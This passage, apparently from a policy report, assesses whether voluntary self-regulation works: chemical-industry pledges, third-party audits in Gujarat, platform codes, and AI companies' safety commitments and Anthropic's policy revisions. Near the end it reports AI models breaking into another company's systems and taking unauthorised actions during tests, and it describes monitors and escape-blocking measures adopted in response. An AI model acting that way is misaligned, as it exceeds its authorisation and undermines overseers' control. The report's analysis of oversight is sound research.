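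Companies that joined polluted more than comparable companies that stayed out, as adverse selection predicts. They were also larger and better known, so some probably joined because the industry's bad reputation could hurt them more. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Neither analysis showed any benefit from membership.

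The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and it improved faster after 1990 than before. The acceleration came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned activists' attention to companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's effect, because the programme also changed how non-members behaved.

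Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) dealt with selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Its method relies on companies joining with all their plants at once. If a company joins because of local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Comparing the Louisiana plant with similar non-member plants therefore gives a fairer estimate of the programme's effect. The method fails if cleaning up one plant also makes it cheaper to clean up another.

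They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 percent a year, so joining offset nearly four years of that decline. The size of this effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found a 7 to 9 percent increase in air pollution per worker, in only some of its analyses. In both drafts, members didn't cut pollution more than comparable plants. One possible reason for an increase is that membership protected companies from outside pressure, so they made less effort.

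Accidents are an exception. The same two economists found that self-regulation could improve safety. Accidents cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year, according to their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. A company pays for much of the damage when its plant explodes, while other people bear most of the harm from its routine emissions, so it has a stronger reason to follow safety advice, even if nobody checks.

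### Adding an outside certifier

The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry answered its critics by pointing out that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced outside verification of a new security programme. From 2005, every member had to obtain outside certification. This made a useful test because the programme already had members, and the main change was that someone now checked them.

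Certification made no detectable difference to emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' plants with those from other chemical plants before and after certification was introduced. It used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect. The emissions data don't support King's more favourable view in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), where he cites a government report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise.

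A certifier can only check what a company has promised. If the company promises to run a management system, the certifier can confirm that the system exists without checking whether emissions are falling. An auditor of the EU code has the same difficulty when a platform promises to "help" users but doesn't commit to a number.

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, has a better record. It also requires outside certification and sets no pollution limits. In a 2005 study of about 3,700 American facilities, Potoski and Prakash found that getting certified improved compliance with government regulations. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for Responsible Care, because a plant can comply with the law more reliably without cutting its total emissions. Plants also chose to seek ISO certification, whereas Responsible Care imposed it on existing members. If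 well-run plants are more likely to apply, statistical adjustments may not fully separate the effect of certification from that of good management.

### Inspections and threats

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American plants covered by the Clean Air Act that had promised regulators they would police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and if the plants had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to do so.

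Short and Toffel argue that inspections helped and threats didn't because threats undermine a company's own sense of obligation. The calculation with 80 measures suggests another explanation, which is that a threat that goes away once a company signs rewards only signing, while continued inspections raise the expected penalty for not acting. Selection could also contribute, because regulators tend to threaten plants that already have problems.

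The result about poor compliers is the most relevant to the information schemes, because a pledge seems least likely to work on the companies whose behaviour most needs to change. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

### Auditing the auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm may work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and can lose its licence for a false report.

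But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000. At least some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had never taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of these for two years of reformed audits, which differed from ordinary ones in four ways:

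- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, which was enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges remeasured a random fifth of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the auditor earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the readings matched the rechecks.

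Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the ordinary system. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' measurements for both groups.

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Same, according to rechecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audits | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Reformed audits | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

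The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Under the ordinary system, auditors had tended to report readings just below the limit, which were less likely to attract attention. For fine particles in boiler smoke, they reported 73 percent of plants as being between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The engineers found only 19 percent in that range.

Some audit firms worked under both the old and the reformed system at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants it audited under the reformed one. So even if more honest firms volunteered for the reformed system, that doesn't explain the result.

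About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the ordinary group. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group, and falls to 0.11 if the top 1 percent of readings are capped.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, and most of them were still over the limit afterwards. They probably responded to honest audits because they had reason to fear what the regulator would do with the results. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70 percent of cases. For readings up to one and a half times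 the limit, it did so in fewer than 10 percent.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Two clues come from comparisons that weren't randomised. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors became more accurate at ordinary plants after an engineer had recently rechecked one of their clients.

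The parts probably also depend on one another. With a higher fee but no rechecks, auditors could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. With rechecks alone, plants could still hire whichever auditor was known to be lenient. The experiment lasted two years, which was too short to learn whether auditors and engineers would eventually collude.

### Five candidate features

These studies point to five features that may make companies keep a pledge: a specific promise that outsiders can check by counting, a checker that the company neither picks nor pays, repeated tests, a real penalty such as expulsion or a fine, and a regulator that is already watching. The evidence for them is uneven. Experimental evidence from Gujarat supports combining independent checking with repeated tests, in a place where the regulator already punished serious violations. No study here varied only the precision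 of a promise.

The case for penalties relies partly on a comparison between the nuclear and chemical industries. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise safety standards. King and Lenox cite research that judged the institute highly successful. It twice passed its assessment of a member to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But nuclear power had fewer companies than the chemical industry and less competition between them, so the threat of a shutdown may not be the main reason for the institute's success.

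The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) gives a longer list of success factors, including clear objectives, monitoring, sanctions and broad participation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, drew the list from 23 consumer schemes. Few had been independently evaluated, and the OECD left out areas where self-regulation had failed. The features that successful schemes share may be just as common among failed ones, so the list is a better guide to what practitioners consider important than to what works.

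The table below applies the five features to the information schemes. A checker counts as independent only if the company neither picks nor pays it. The last three columns show the compliance that researchers or officials observed.

| Scheme | Countable promise | Independent checker | Repeated tests | Penalty | Regulator watching | Reporting | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
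| EU disinformation code, 2022 to June 2025 | In places | No | No | None | Partly | Average grade 1.9 out of 3 in 2023 | Mixed; TikTok and Meta ran fact-checking programmes, YouTube did not | No clear link between membership and false posts |
| Same code since July 2025 | In places | No; platforms hire the auditors | Yearly audits | Possible DSA fine | Yes | Reports filed | Four signatory services removed 30% of fake accounts in a test | No clear early fall in false posts |
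| EU hate-speech code, 2016–2022 | Yes | Yes | Seven rounds | None in the code | Yes | Not graded | Notices reviewed in a day rose from 40% to 90%, then fell to 64% | Not measured |
| Same code since 2025 | Yes | Yes, for notices | Yes | Possible DSA fine | Yes | Five of seven platforms gave results in their audit reports | 58% of notices reviewed in a day | Not measured |
| Munich accord | No | No | No | None | No | Companies addressed 66% of commitments on average | No before-and-after test | Not measured |
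| Platforms' labels for AI content | Yes | Yes; journalists | Two rounds | Bad publicity | New laws due in 2026 | Not graded | 33% of posts labelled, with most platforms improving later | Labels lowered belief, sometimes in true claims too |
| Australian disinformation code | In places | Partly; a complaints committee | No | Expulsion | Yes, but without powers | Too little consistent data | One serious breach, by X | Not measured |
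| TRUSTe privacy seal | Few limits on conduct | No | Promised yearly, sometimes skipped | Loss of the seal, rarely used | The FTC, after years | Not graded | 5.4% of sites untrustworthy, against 2.5% without the seal | Not measured |
| Certified children's apps | Yes | No | Unclear | Legal penalties | Yes | Most certifiers published no list of apps | 10.1% sent location or contact data without consent, against 4.8% of all apps | Not measured |
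| NewsGuard | Some criteria | Yes | Yes | A lower score | No | Many sites added disclosures | A quarter of sites raised their scores | No average change in what readers chose |
| Journalism Trust Initiative | Some criteria | No; outlets hire the auditor | When certificates are renewed | No certificate | No | 600 of 2,000 outlets published answers | No independent study | Not measured |

The percentages in different rows aren't comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty and the testers chose different cases. For example, reviewing 64 percent of notices within a day can't be ranked against labelling 33 percent of AI-made posts.

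### Features that come together

The table can't show whether a precise promise would work without a tester, or a fine without a regulator looking for violations. It has only 11 rows, while the five features can be combined in 32 ways, and several features nearly always appear together. The hate-speech code combines a countable promise, independent monitors and repeated tests, because monitors can repeat the same test every year only if the promise is precise enough to test. In both EU codes, the possible fine comes from the same law that gives the regulator its powers.

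The effect of independent testing is also hard to judge, because testing affects what researchers can see as well as what companies do. The clearest improvements in the table are in hate-speech reviews and AI labels, where outsiders measured the same action more than once. Companies under the Munich accord may have improved too, but nobody ran the tests that would have shown it. New laws were also approaching in both areas where improvement was measured.

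Schemes have a weaker record when the checkers depend on the companies they check, at least where researchers have measured conduct. TRUSTe and the certifiers of children's apps approved sites and apps that were, on average, no better than uncertified ones. These findings fit the Gujarat results, although neither the TRUSTe study nor the app study observed the sites or apps before they were certified.

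### Cases that fit badly

BBBOnLine and TRUSTe both charged the sites they certified, but BBBOnLine had a better record, probably because its entry rules were stricter. Strict entry rules may partly substitute for an independent checker, but they do so by selecting better members, so BBBOnLine's record isn't evidence that it changed anyone's behaviour.

Children's apps had three of the five features (a countable promise, legal penalties and a regulator), but certified apps still did no better than others. Certification also brought more lenient enforcement, so it may have lowered the expected penalty for certified companies. A regulator that relies on a weak certifier may watch companies less closely than it would without one.

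After the hate-speech code came under the DSA, platforms reviewed a smaller share of notices within a day than in 2022. The test had changed, so compliance may not have fallen, but the figures are no evidence that adding legal force quickly improves performance.

X is the hardest case to explain by design features. It left the disinformation code, yet it removed far more of the fake accounts in the NATO centre's test than any signatory in the comparison. The DSA can't explain the gap, because it also applied to the signatories. X probably had its own reasons to remove fake accounts, just as chemical companies had their own reasons to prevent explosions. How much a company would gain from an action without a pledge may predict compliance better than any of the five design features, none of which measures that gain.

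## Whether AI companies have kept their frontier safety commitments

X seems to remove fake accounts for its own reasons, regardless of what it has signed. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have promised some things that may go against their interests, such as holding back a model that is ready to sell. They made their main joint promises to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and several have also written their own policies. As with the Munich accord, there is no penalty for breaking the joint promises, and nobody is appointed to check that companies keep them.

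### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models by attacking them (red-teaming), share information about risks, and guard their model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-made sound and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The companies intended to keep these promises until laws covered the same issues.

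*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* grades all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the original wording. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76 percent of the time. The whole team settled their disagreements.

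OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77 and Microsoft 73, while Apple came last with 13. The 16 companies averaged 54 percent. They did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company guards its models, though it may still do so. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reason not to describe their security in detail, and some signatories develop few models that need guarding. Still, at least one company disclosed enough to earn each of the three points for security, so the need for secrecy doesn't justify every zero.

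High scores can also mislead. Companies did best on marking AI-made content, averaging 92 percent, but many got full scores because they made no audio or image tools and so had nothing to mark. The eight companies that did make such tools averaged 84 percent. A company can earn points by documenting a marking programme, even if few users see the result. In Indicator's 2025 test, Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools.

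The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also undermined it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some of the abuse impossible to detect. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, though they would probably have advertised this anyway.

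The study scored each company only once, so it can't show whether the pledge changed the companies' behavior. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. The extra two months can hardly explain this gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. The researchers suspect that the commitments already suited the early signatories' businesses better, which would make the gap a selection effect.

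### Who published a safety framework

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which the risks from a model become intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them. A company that couldn't stay below them would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". Outsiders were supposed to be able to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. Companies could change their approach later if they published their reasons.

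At the 2023 summit at Bletchley in Britain, four leading developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported in February 2025 that most of the 16 companies had left at least one part of their promise unmet by the Seoul deadline. It named Meta, Mistral and xAI among them, according to the press release *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). This test is stricter than checking whether a company published a framework, because a company could publish one on time and still fail by leaving out something it had promised to include.

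Four more companies joined after the summit, which brought the total to 20. By December 2025, 12 of them had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* allows a breakdown:

| | Framework published | Something narrower | No framework |
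|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original signatories | 10 | 2 (IBM, Samsung) | 4 (Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI) |
| 4 later signatories | 2 (Magic, Nvidia) | 0 | 2 (01.AI, Minimax) |

Ten months after the deadline, six of the 20 signatories to the Seoul commitments still hadn't published the document they had promised. Publishing it is one of the easiest of the commitments to keep, and anyone can check whether a signatory has done so.

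### Promises that are hard to break

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what the 12 companies had committed to. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Firm commitments scored higher than statements of what a company might do.

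The table sets these grades beside the White House scores.

| Company | SaferAI grade for its framework | White House score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| G42 | 24% | Did not sign |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% (Google) |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% |
| Magic | 11% | Did not sign |
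| Naver | 10% | Did not sign |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

Stelling and colleagues graded the wording of the companies' frameworks, not what the companies did, and the median grade was 18 percent. They used a demanding standard, drawn from industries with decades of practice. But a company that copied the best passage on each criterion from the other frameworks would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. G42's third-place grade calls for some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework.

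Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to describe important steps, including a pause in development. All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often relied on words like "severe". Some measure their risk against their competitors', so if every company lowered its standards, each could look no worse than before.

If a company promises to add "appropriate" safeguards before it releases a model that poses a "severe" risk, an outsider who wants to show that it broke the promise has to prove that the risk was severe and the safeguards were inappropriate, but the company decides what both words mean. The company could instead promise not to release any model that solves more than 20 of 100 specified virology problems until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying and failing to get past its safeguards. Anyone with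 the test results and the testers' records could then tell whether it had kept its promise.

Vague wording also weakens penalties that a law adds later. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

xAI clearly breached its framework's commitment to share the results of its safety evaluations when it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

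xAI's thresholds tell a different story. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework appeared in August, six months after the Seoul deadline, without those thresholds. xAI never broke its final framework's limits on cyber capabilities, because by then it had removed them.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

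A company may revise a promise because it has learned something or because it wants to avoid breaking it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case for studying the difference, because the company has published every version since September 2023 and a log of changes. The policy originally used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. ASL-3, for example, is meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and to stop criminals from stealing the model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined.

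Anthropic described version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It pledged that if a model in training became too capable for the security around it, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include most of the demanding safeguards for future models, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company now promises to delay a model only in certain competitive situations.

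| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals | Pause until the safeguards are in place | Delay as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| All its close rivals have strong safety measures | Same | Match or exceed them, and delay as needed |
| A close rival has weak safety measures | Same, but Anthropic might lower its requirements if the rival posed a serious risk to the world | No duty to delay |

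The old promise was weaker than it sounded, because a footnote to version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. Anthropic had also put ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025, so its explicit promise to pause training until it had ASL-3 security no longer restricted it much. In 2026 the company mainly gave up a general promise about future models, for which it had not yet defined the safeguards.

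The new promises to delay are narrower still. They cover only models that could speed up research dramatically, for instance by compressing two years of recent AI progress into one. The promise to match careful rivals also requires "strong evidence" about all of them. If Anthropic had three close rivals, all careful, and an independent 70 percent chance of confirming this for each one, it would have about a 34 percent chance of confirming it for all three (0.7³). Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

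Han and colleagues' model of an AI race suggests that a promise can still have some value when it depends on what rivals do. But in that model someone could detect and punish cheating, and Anthropic's policy alone can't provide detection or punishment.

### The reasons for the change and the case against it

Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

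Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together, but it found that governments moved slowly and had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth. A single company may also be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a study by RAND, an American research institute, which concluded that security against the most capable states is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose.

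Its central argument is that if one careful developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. On this view, keeping the old promise could have made the world less safe.

Critics say AI companies are retreating from their safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic reverse changes it made in version 3.0 of its framework, and describes companies' frameworks generally as having "weak teeth". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping promises to pause. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic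 AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. But the reviewers ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, with a C+, so they were not hostile to it in particular.

The objection is strong because a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company and rivals are unlikely to follow. If a company can withdraw the promise as that moment approaches, the promise restrains it only when pausing would do it little harm. Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had competitors, but it may have learned since then that governments would not step in and that its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold.

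Much of the disagreement is about what would happen if a leading developer paused alone. Anthropic's argument would be strong if the others overtook it, but if the pause alarmed governments or embarrassed rivals into slowing down, the old promise would have been worth keeping. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so its own experience offered no evidence of what a pause would do.

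It is also unclear whether Anthropic kept its Seoul commitments. These include a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company can't keep below its thresholds, and Anthropic had written in version 2.2 of its policy that the policy helped to satisfy them. Version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with that promise. But the Seoul text also lets signatories' approaches "evolve" as long as they explain themselves publicly, which Anthropic did at length. Anthropic can therefore argue that it complied with the text, even though it withdrew much of what made the promise demanding.

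### Learning or lowering the bar

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its safety policy and reported several lapses, which are still listed on its website (Anthropic, 2026). In one, it finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests of poorer quality, which is plausible, but the extension also made a late evaluation much less likely.

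In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the dangers ASL-3 addresses. That may be right, but the timing matters because a company under pressure to meet a standard has more reason to find its requirements excessive.

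Outsiders could do more with companies' explanations for changing their commitments if companies gave them before a requirement became inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They warn that unless companies log their changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or retreating from them. Anthropic publishes both, which is why its revisions attract more detailed criticism than those of less open companies.

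Version 3.0 also added duties. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It must seek outside review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company can't stop them from publishing criticism, though it can require them to protect confidential information.

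The roadmap's goals are not binding. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of them by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for carrying out the projects. That is a reasonable next step, but launching a project is much easier than making it succeed, so launching them was weak evidence of better security.

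Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the changes pointed in different directions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in version 3.4, records them:

- Version 3.1 (April) made clear that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it.
- Version 3.2 (April) gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.
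- Version 3.3 (May) revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.
- Version 3.4 (July) required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed material from a public risk report, but also reduced the number of employees guaranteed a full copy, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200.

Version 3.4 also changed the threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it down by as much. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. However, outsiders would now find it harder to contest the company's decision, because a model could contribute enormously to research and still fall below the threshold.

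In the same version, Anthropic partly offsets the loss of the old promise by saying it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even in situations its formal commitments don't cover. But an outsider could hardly ever show that the company had failed to strongly consider a pause.

### Similar changes at other companies

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated promises to pause at specified levels of danger. That judgment rests mainly on public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. It shows that the written promises changed, but not that any of the four companies passed a danger level at which its old promise would have required a pause.

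Google DeepMind and OpenAI had kept considerable freedom even before these changes. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary". OpenAI had an internal safety advisory group to review risks, but the company's leaders could make decisions without the group's participation. A board committee could review those decisions and the full board could reverse them, which was a stronger check than most of the 12 companies had.

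The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Some of these still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The companies wrote more about how they manage risk, but at least four of the five promised less about when they would stop. Counting pages or frameworks would not have revealed the weaker promises. In 2025, platforms made a partly similar change to their commitments under the EU disinformation code, dropping demanding ones before audits began but keeping most of the administrative ones.

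### Pauses that no pledge required

OpenAI and Anthropic nonetheless paused some training in 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI halted some training for two weeks in August, after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents, in one of which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test.

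Nolan links both pauses to these incidents, not to thresholds in the companies' frameworks. Anthropic paused even though it had already dropped its general promise to pause unilaterally. This counts against the view that companies stop only when a written commitment forces them to. It also suggests that withdrawing a promise doesn't prove the behaviour has ended, as the platforms' fact-checking programmes showed in 2025.

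Other pressures were strong at the time, so a pause protected the company as well as everyone else. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Both were also reportedly preparing to go public, and investors may dislike companies whose models break into other people's computers.

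Both companies made changes that may outlast the pauses. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes and stops the activity if they can't resolve the problem in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Starting in April, before the incidents, it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. These steps take substantial resources, but the companies themselves supplied the accounts of them.

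### What the pledges can take credit for

The Seoul commitments probably produced some of the frameworks, though not the most important ones. Anthropic published its policy eight months before the summit and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months of that. The commitments could therefore have produced at most nine of the 12 frameworks. Some of those nine companies might have written one anyway, because customers, investors or lawmakers had begun to expect it.

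All 12 companies that had published a framework had signed the Seoul commitments, but signing made no visible difference among five Chinese companies. 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI had signed, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not, and none of the five had published a framework. The sample is tiny, but pressure at home may therefore matter more than a signature at a foreign summit.

There is better evidence that a company's own policy can change what it does. Anthropic reports that it developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous chemical and biological content to comply with its ASL-3 standard. It couldn't establish whether its model had crossed the threshold that required these safeguards, and it might have used that uncertainty to argue against the added burden, but it activated them anyway. This is the company's own account, and fear of scandal or lawsuits could have led it to build similar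 filters. Still, the policy at least gave staff a standard that the filters had to meet before launch.

The White House commitments are the hardest to link to any change in behavior, because the companies repeated many of them at Seoul and promised again in the Munich accord to mark AI-made content. Anthropic cited a single policy as helping to meet both its White House and Seoul commitments. Evaluators who score each pledge separately can count one action as a success for several pledges, even though the company acted only once and may have done so for another reason.

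The old promise to pause can't be credited for the 2026 pauses, since Anthropic had withdrawn its version. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". A pledge could add that predictability. When a company announces a pause only after it has begun or ended, competitors can't plan around it or be sure that the company will pause again the next time they do.

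## How frontier AI commitments could be checked, and how far the earlier lessons apply

When an AI company says it has paused training, its rivals have to trust it unless an outsider can inspect its work. Until recently, outside testers usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only the company's staff use it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors that use.

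In 2026 some companies began to let outsiders read confidential documents and work in their offices, and governments began to enforce laws on frontier AI. The table compares the main arrangements, including the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026.

| Check | Who chooses and pays the checker | What the checker may see | What it may publish | What follows a failure |
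|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic chooses, with its Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval; the policy doesn't say who pays | The private report, with only legally necessary redactions | Criticism, but no confidential information | Nothing automatic |
| METR's staff at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR, which took no fee for its autumn assessment | Internal tools and data | Conclusions; Anthropic can redact evidence | Nothing automatic |
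| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI chose them; at least one takes no fee | Agreed models, records and staff | Findings, after OpenAI has requested redactions | Nothing automatic |
| California's SB 53 | State officials, at public expense | Published frameworks, incident reports and confidential summaries | Anonymised yearly summaries | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | The company picks any outside evaluator; the European Commission enforces the law | The Commission can demand documents and test models | Safety frameworks, often redacted | Fines under the AI Act |
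| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Federal officials, at public expense | Documents and testimony they demand | Complaints and orders | A settlement or court order |
| Paris Call | Nobody with a formal role | Not specified | Alerts about serious incidents | Bad publicity |

### Reading what the public can't

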